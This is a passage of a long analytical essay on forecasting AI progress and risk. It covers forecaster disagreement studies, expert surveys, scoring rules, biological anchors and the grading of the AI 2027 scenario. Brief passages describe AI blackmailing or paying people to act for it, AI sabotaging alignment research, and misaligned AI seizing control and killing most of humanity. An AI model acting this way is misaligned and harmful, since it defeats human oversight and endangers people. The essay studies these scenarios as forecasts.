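Other events would widen the gap between the groups. One question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, a concerned participant, gave this a 20 percent chance. Riley's forecast of catastrophe would fall from 30 to 15 percent if it happened and rise to 33.8 percent if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic, gave it a 1 percent chance and put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion whatever the researchers said. Because Claire thinks the event is so unlikely, she would expect Riley's forecast to rise and the gap between them to grow by about a tenth.

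These numbers are fragile. One question asked about two hypothetical AI disasters, the second worse than the first. When participants had ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise their estimate of the risk to 37 percent. When they had an hour, the median was 17 percent, lower than their initial estimate. With only 22 participants, the researchers also couldn't reliably rank most of the cruxes.

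The study also looked at only one event at a time. Several surprises together might change people's minds much more than any one of them, and the events are probably correlated. The results are good evidence that no single question on the list would settle the dispute by 2030, but weaker evidence that the dispute will be unchanged after everything that happens by then.

### What the groups expect after 2030

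The groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of the economically relevant areas of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But they disagreed about how soon this would give AI power over the world. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen.

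The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few percent of tasks might take much longer to automate, as with self-driving cars. An AI system needs some way to act in the physical world, and robots might lag behind software. Governments or companies might also decide not to use the most powerful systems widely, and the median sceptic put the chance of this by 2100 at about 20 percent. Concerned participants replied that an AI system could pay or blackmail people to act for it, and that AI would speed up its own development.

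Participants also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The table gives medians, so the periods need not add up to the total:

| When a bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
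| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The groups' totals are similar, but they disagree about both the date and the kind of danger. The date matters because someone who expects trouble in the 2300s has little reason to slow AI down today. As for the kind of danger, the median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02 percent. The sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group that people would misuse AI and make life miserable. Most evidence that anyone can forecast world events covers periods of up to two years, so forecasts for the year 3023 deserve little weight.

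Some of the disagreement could come from the wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was about as worried as the concerned group overall, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. The same reader asked whether AI would count as the main force in the world if people chose to follow AI advisers that served them well. But the two groups still disagreed about a less extreme disaster, the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. Their median forecasts were 1 and 32 percent.

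### Different habits of reasoning

The groups also had different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly and that a long chain of specific events is unlikely. Concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and they thought survival required a long chain of successes. Carlsmith and Soares differ in a similar way, since Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong and Soares lists things that must go right. Disagreements about AI may therefore partly be about which outcome to treat as the default.

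The groups also trusted different people. The sceptics' best crux was whether superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030. The concerned group's best crux for the same period was whether alignment researchers would become much less worried, a question the median sceptic considered irrelevant. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. Participants might also just follow their friends, and the study couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

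This explanation is the hardest to test, because researchers can use "worldview" to account for any disagreement that the other explanations don't. Most of the evidence for it is the team's interpretation of participants' comments. Personality may also play a part, since the sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. A better test would give both groups long theoretical arguments about other subjects, using questions whose answers the researchers know but the participants don't. If the concerned group trusted such arguments more often, the researchers could check whether that trust was justified.

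Different values don't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, and Koçak and colleagues found the same for podcast guests. Many sceptics in the 2023 study considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One said that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 percent chance. If others think the same way, people might be able to agree on what to do without first agreeing on the size of the risk.

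### Surveys of advice

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found broad agreement when they asked experts directly what AI companies should do. Their 2023 paper, *New Survey*, reports answers from 51 of the 92 experts they invited, who worked at AI companies, universities and other organisations. The survey listed 50 safety practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and a majority supported 49 of them. On average, 85 percent of respondents agreed with a practice and fewer than 5 percent disagreed.

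Nearly all respondents supported assessing risks before releasing a powerful model, testing it for dangerous abilities and paying outsiders to audit it. Only 16 percent disagreed with the most disputed practice, withholding models much more capable than any that exist. Respondents from AI companies supported the practices more strongly on average than those from universities or civil society.

Broader goals seem to divide people much more, as Muehlhauser had found when he consulted experts. In October and November 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied the question more systematically. It invited 229 people who knew about AI governance, and 107 responded. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and what overall plan could get humanity safely through the arrival of transformative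 AI. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request and under conditions, so the public evidence of disagreement about goals is still mostly Muehlhauser's account.

The 2023 survey may exaggerate agreement because of its wording. One statement was that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Someone who thinks current models are already that dangerous can agree with it, and so can someone who expects no model to be that dangerous for 50 years. Other statements called for "appropriate" restrictions and "adequate" protection against spies. Experts who agree with these statements could still disagree about every actual case.

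The survey also didn't ask about trade-offs, so an expert could support all 50 practices without saying which ones a company should keep if it only had the staff for ten. The sample leaned towards agreement too, because the team chose people for their expertise in safety and governance and considered whether they were likely to take part.

But there is probably a real difference between practices and goals. A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities learns something useful almost regardless of what its rivals do. A campaign to slow AI down might help or harm depending on how rivals and governments respond, so people can disagree about which it would do. The survey offers some support for this idea. The five practices with the lowest average support were notifying other companies before releasing a model, avoiding large jumps in capability, letting rivals' researchers examine models,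 notifying people whom a model will harm, and notifying a government. All of them depend on other people's reactions or could weaken a company's position against its rivals. Outside audits are a partial exception to this pattern, but the company chooses the auditor.

A more basic objection to these surveys is that researchers can't work out which goals help by polling people. They have to start from the outcome they want to avoid, reason backwards to what would prevent it, look for obstacles and try to break each proposed plan. The most useful result might be a goal that nobody had thought to include in the survey. A hundred answers also contain much less evidence than they seem to if most respondents got their opinions from the same few reports.

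Surveys can still do things that this kind of analysis can't. If a survey shows that almost every expert would recommend an audit, a company's board is more likely to pay for one. A list of 53 goals shows newcomers how many options there are, and two training programmes have used the Rethink Priorities report for that purpose. But such lists go out of date quickly. The survey closed just before the release of ChatGPT, which made possible some policies that had seemed unachievable.

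A future survey could borrow from the 2023 collaboration and ask, for each goal, how likely it is to do more harm than good and which event would change the respondent's mind. Suppose supporters of a slowdown said they would oppose it if a Chinese company was about to take the lead, and opponents said they would support it if no Chinese company was. Researchers would then know that studying Chinese companies could settle the disagreement over a slowdown, even if the two sides never agreed on the chance of a catastrophe.

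## Scoring forecasts about AI

The outcomes of some questions from the 2022 tournament are now known, so researchers can grade the participants' forecasts on them. Grading a probability takes care, because someone who gave an event a 30 percent chance wasn't simply wrong if it happened.

### How to score a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts, so that about 30 percent of the events they call 30 percent likely happen. But a calibrated forecast can still be of little use. Suppose three of ten AI companies will release a new model next month. A forecaster who gives every company a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which companies to watch. A better-informed forecaster gives five companies a 60 percent chance and the others 0, and all three releases come from those five. This forecaster is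 just as well calibrated and much more helpful, because the forecast rules out half the companies.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. For each question the penalty is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. In the example, the first forecaster's average penalty is 0.21 and the second's is 0.12.

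The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. A penalty equal to the distance between *p* and *o* would not have this property. Someone who believed an event was 30 percent likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 0. When the distance is squared, as in the Brier score, the expected penalties for those answers are 0.21 and 0.30. In general, a person who believes the probability is *q* and answers *p* expects a penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

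In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the tournament had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The superforecasters' penalty is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1. If AI had failed, both penalties would have been below 0.01, so the experts' higher forecast would have added very little to their penalty.

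The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It separates the two groups more, with penalties of 3.8 and 2.5. But a single surprise can't show that anyone is badly calibrated, since an event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times.

### The tournament's first results

By the time of the institute's report, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Four of them concerned AI's results on the olympiad and on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

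| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that raised all four scores. Counted as one surprise, the results are only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely.

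The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster change in general. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

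Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

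Short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so the results give a funder no reason to adopt the most accurate forecasters' estimate of the risk from AI. The lack of correlation doesn't show that the worried and the unworried are equally likely to be right, because thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly and many of them had nothing to do with AI. The sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study also disagreed mostly about what will happen after 2030, and a test score from 2024 can't show who is right about that. A forecaster's record is therefore more useful for judging how soon AI will reach some level of ability than for judging whether people could contain a misaligned system.

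An earlier set of contests on forecasting AI abilities had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes forecasts of AI test scores that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it the most. By the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

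### Newer forecasts

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress during 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

A second source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored many of its forecasts and others from the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes his own. The table combines results from both:

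| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
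| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

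Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but AI passed that score a year early. The AI Digest respondents predicted the 2025 score almost exactly. People who expect rapid progress will look skilful in a year when progress is rapid, so their accuracy in such a year isn't strong evidence of better judgement. Within the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

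The respondents' forecasts about danger were less accurate. Their median forecasts gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that AI could give useful help to a beginner trying to make a weapon. All three ratings went up. The average Brier penalty for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time, though three questions are too few to tell much about skill.

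Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that actual progress ran at 58 to 66 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. Yet even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

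The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, so his penalty is about 0.86 if the solution holds up.

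He explains his errors in a way other forecasters can use. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one was right. He also misread low scores on tests where progress is roughly exponential at first. On such a test, going from 10 to 20 percent takes only as much improvement as going from 2 to 4, so a model that has just reached 10 percent may not need much more to reach 20.

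Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now, and the AI Digest respondents expected three times as much public concern as there was. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that popular forecasts are now too high for real work. He says data from inside OpenAI show that the length of task AI can reliably complete there grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the usual charts predicted. Those charts are based on tasks that a computer can grade, and office work is messier. Revenue is some evidence against him because customers are paying for AI, but it doesn't measure the length of the tasks they trust AI to finish.

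When predictions in the annual State of AI Report are wrong, they tend to be early. The report has published predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of the dispute. Through the 2024 edition, it scored 75 percent on predictions about what the industry would do and 38 percent on those about geopolitics, counting each partial hit as half.

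The predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can check their calibration, and the report's writers grade their own predictions. This matters most in the latest round, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses out of ten. The score is between 20 and 70 percent, depending on how much credit the partial hits get.

### What went wrong with biological anchors

Errors in a forecast are easier to find when it comes from a model, because a critic can change one input and rerun the model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report estimating when transformative AI would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

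Cotra began with how much computation the human brain performs, and estimated how much it would take to train an AI system of similar power using 2020 methods. Because nobody knew the right comparison, she used several "anchors" and took a weighted average. One was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution, on the reasoning that evolution had "trained" the human brain. She then estimated how fast the computing power available for training would grow as companies spent more and chips got cheaper, and how fast algorithmic progress would reduce the computation needed for the same result. The product of these rates gives the growth in "effective" computing power, and transformative AI becomes possible when effective computing power reaches the amount required.

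Suppose the requirement is a trillion (10¹²) times the effective computing power available in 2020. If effective computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years. That is 22 years at the growth rate implied by Cotra's inputs (*g* of about 3.6) and 12 years at the rate estimated from later data (*g* of 10.7). Her own calculation was more complicated, with a range of requirements and growth that slowed over time, but it was sensitive to the growth rate for the same reason.

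In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander examined the error using John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the shortfall in *g* came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better methods would make computation about 1.3 times as productive each year, while the later estimate was 3 times. Most of the rest came from companies running their training for longer, which the model did not account for. When Crox put the newer numbers into the later version, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

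Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. She lowered that rate because she thought progress on transformative AI might be slower. But matching the 2012 system was by then an easy task, and researchers later found that methods improve much faster on hard ones. The model also treated algorithmic progress as a fixed trend. Using a range of possible rates would have shown how much the forecast depended on this input and made early dates look less unlikely.

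Astral Codex Ten treats the case as a near success in which one wrong input spoiled a good method. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the method was unsound. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor belongs to nematodes, a kind of tiny worm, and it is hard to see what they have to do with how much computing power AI needs. Averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measure of the same thing, but not if the person making them doesn't understand the subject. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the result, which supports the number without justifying the other anchors.

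There is also a dispute about whether Cotra chose her inputs to fit a date that already seemed reasonable. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure had favoured a respectable date, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the result looked reasonable again. Alexander thought this unlikely, because she had used the only suitable study she could find. The reader replied that when Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022, she gave roughly five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. So other defensible choices had been available. The report alone doesn't show which account is right, but modellers could guard against the problem by publishing their inputs before calculating a date.

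The corrected date of 2030 is also less impressive than it looks. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Alexander can only compare 2030 with what other people now expect. And the correction depends on how one measures algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. If that had been the rate since 2020, the simple formula above would give a wait of only five to seven years.

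Cotra's own expectations have moved much further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) quoted Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". "Naively" is an important qualification, and she has also asked for far more and better evidence. Still, anyone who made long-term plans around 2052 would have had to rewrite them within six years.

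### Questions that are easy to score

The wording of a question can make the answers hard to interpret. In its first survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would later choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute presented this as a 23 percent chance that progress would be rapid. A critic pointed out that the two aren't the same. A panellist who is certain that 23 percent of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives that answer, and so might one who sees a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose it. The institute revised both the report and its announcement.

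The choice of questions can distort a track record even when the wording is clear. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of a world with a 2 percent chance of a terrible pandemic each year. A forecaster who always says 0 will have a better record than one who correctly says 2 percent, until a pandemic happens. Even then their Brier scores barely differ. After 49 years without a pandemic and one year with one, the total penalty is 1.00 for the first forecaster and 0.98 for the second. The logarithmic score, by contrast, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0 for something that then happens.

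This could explain some of the superforecasters' trouble with AI. A person who has learned from hundreds of short-term questions that things usually change less than expected will do well until something changes quickly. For this reason, Sempere doubts that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, though he mentions one study in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead with an average Brier score of 0.07. That is a good score, but slow-moving variables are the ones for which predicting no change works best.

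Some of the other hurdles he lists matter more to strategists. Forecasters use at least five definitions of human-level AI. Many of the most important questions will be answered only when it is too late to act on the answers. Prizes can also distort forecasts, because someone who expects AI to make everybody rich has little reason to care about winning a small one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that ordinary tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

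Sempere also complains that most AI questions aren't tied to a decision. One tournament asked how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030, and the answer seems unlikely to change what anyone does. He would prefer questions such as whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, which a funder could use. He still thinks forecasting compares reasonably well with the alternatives. People who switch to scenarios, for example, may be even less likely to notice that none of their scenarios fits.

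### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments but forecasts of extinction can't. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. There are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from thousands of smaller impacts and some physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would give a very low estimate that applies to the wrong technology.

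That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could be good enough to justify trusting it. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second is less accurate only on rare events, and the difference in score is tiny compared with ordinary luck. They calculate that telling the two apart with 95 percent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score, so a habit of exaggerating rare dangers would go unnoticed.

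Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation shows that about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If someone accurately gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5 percent chance that none will. So with enough questions about rare events, researchers could catch people who habitually exaggerate. The more serious problem is that they still couldn't show that accuracy about rare earthquakes or coups carries over to extinction by AI.

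Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their essay that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was those of forecasting specialists, not AI experts. On questions about AI itself, the specialists have since done worse than the AI experts.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to speak clearly and track changes. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast reached 45 percent by late January. On February 9, Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The forecast jumped to 70 percent on February 11, and the invasion began on February 24. This example is stronger support for forecasting wars than for forecasting extinction, because wars and military build-ups have happened many times before.

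The reply also makes a stronger case, partly by accident. It imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

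Suppose a safety law is justified only if the risk of extinction from AI is above 1 percent. The tournament's median superforecaster, at 0.38 percent, would reject it, and the median AI expert, at 3 percent, would pass it. A government that distrusts both figures still has to decide whether to pass the law. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. That seems right, and it again supports plans that do tolerably well across many futures.

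To judge what a law would change, a government needs two probabilities of extinction, one with the law and one without. A single probability, even an accurate one, isn't enough because it already includes a guess about how people will respond. It could be low because the danger is small or because the forecaster expects strict laws. Only one of the two probabilities can ever be tested, since the government will either pass the law or not.

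### AI forecasters

Producing those pairs of forecasts used to take a lot of skilled labour, but AI can now do much of it. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus clearly beat the ten best AI systems in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its running test of forecasting skill. The newsletter *Telling the Future* (2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer contest. The newsletter's writer works with Preseen, but a year earlier had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

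Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but the adjustment gets less reliable every month. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead and that AI would catch up in about six months.

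Matching superforecasters may also be a lower standard than it sounds. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. The test had covered 527 forecasters by August 2026. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than they would have by copying the price. None had clearly beaten it, including the best AI system and the superforecasters' median. Strategic questions usually have no such price to copy.

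Still, cheap forecasts could remove one of Sempere's hurdles. A funder usually needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change that, across many possible actions, rather than the probability of a single outcome. Asking people for this is usually too slow and expensive. Telling the Future says that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take its writer a week. Preseen's system is already forecasting which plan from *AI 2040* will most closely resemble what happens, though nobody will be able to score that forecast for years.

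## Judging scenarios

A plan written as a story, such as *AI 2040*, is harder to grade than a probability. The earlier *AI 2027* is full of dates, thefts, votes and treaties, and Kokotajlo and his co-writers never expected all of it to happen. Anyone who judges *AI 2027* in 2028 will first have to decide which parts matter.

### Why detail costs probability and gains belief

Each added detail makes a story less probable, because the whole story comes true only if every part does. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40 percent chance that AI takes over coding by the end of 2027, a 50 percent chance that China then steals the leading model, and a 50 percent chance that the American developer responds by racing ahead. The probability of all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Specifying the AI system's goals lowers it further. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research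 podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled giving the particular goals in *AI 2027* a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. If the goals in this example have a 15 percent chance, the story's probability falls to 1.5 percent.

People often judge a scenario to be more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for a break in relations and 0.47 percent for both an invasion and a break, though the second can't be more likely than the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

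Philip Tetlock found a similar effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After he had experts imagine in detail how various futures for a country might come about, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 percent. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most.

Good writing can have the same effect. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging. The rewriting did not make the scenario more probable, but Lifland thinks it contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

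Choosing the most likely next event at every step makes a scenario too calm. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month, most likely nothing does, but over two years the chance of at least one such shock is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. A writer can include a particular shock, but it will almost certainly be the wrong one. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* had too few shocks.

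It's fairer to judge a scenario by its main claims than by its details, and Lifland says the team tried to make those claims match what it thought most likely. But the year in the title was earlier than most of the writers' own medians. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower.

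### How Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI speeds up the company's own research. China steals the model in early 2027, and within about a year AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and misaligned AI gradually takes control and kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months and switch to a safer design, which works.

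In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated an overall pace multiplier of about 0.65, meaning that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The story starts in April 2025, and its takeoff begins after about 21 months and ends after about 33. Dividing these figures by 0.65 gives a new forecast of 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

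The figure of 0.65 depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean multiplier of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. They explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* that their main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and that they can track its abilities directly.

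For example, if all seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the mean of all 15 predictions were 75 percent, the other eight would average about 53 percent. If computing power were one of five equally weighted categories and the other four also averaged 53 percent, the category average would be (100 + 4 × 53) ÷ 5, or about 62 percent. The same predictions would therefore average 75 or 62 percent depending only on the weighting. The reason for averaging by category is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if the team had published the rule with the story.

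### One prediction by hand

Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a multiplier of 0.19 on the predicted pace (2.5 ÷ 13).

That fits the definition of pace only if every point is equally hard to gain, but the last points on a test are usually harder. Comparing the odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), on a logarithmic scale allows for this. The predicted rise is then ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.79, and the actual rise is 0.13. The multiplier becomes 0.16, so the prediction was far too high on either scale.

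The grading date matters more. By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9 percent, a gain of 8.9 points in about nine months. If "mid-2025" means August, AI gains 13 points in about four months in the scenario. The multiplier is then about 0.3, meaning that actual progress was about 0.3 times as fast as in the scenario.

If the prediction scored 0.19, leaving out this one low result would raise the mean from 75 to 79 percent but hardly change the median. This helps explain why the median was higher than the mean.

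Vaguer predictions left more room for judgement. The story predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would not recur in 2025. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Kokotajlo and his co-writers had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, but Grok's was only partly provoked, so Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't say whether it counted. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's site raised a similar problem with the claim that companies would update their models "frequently", a word the story never defined.

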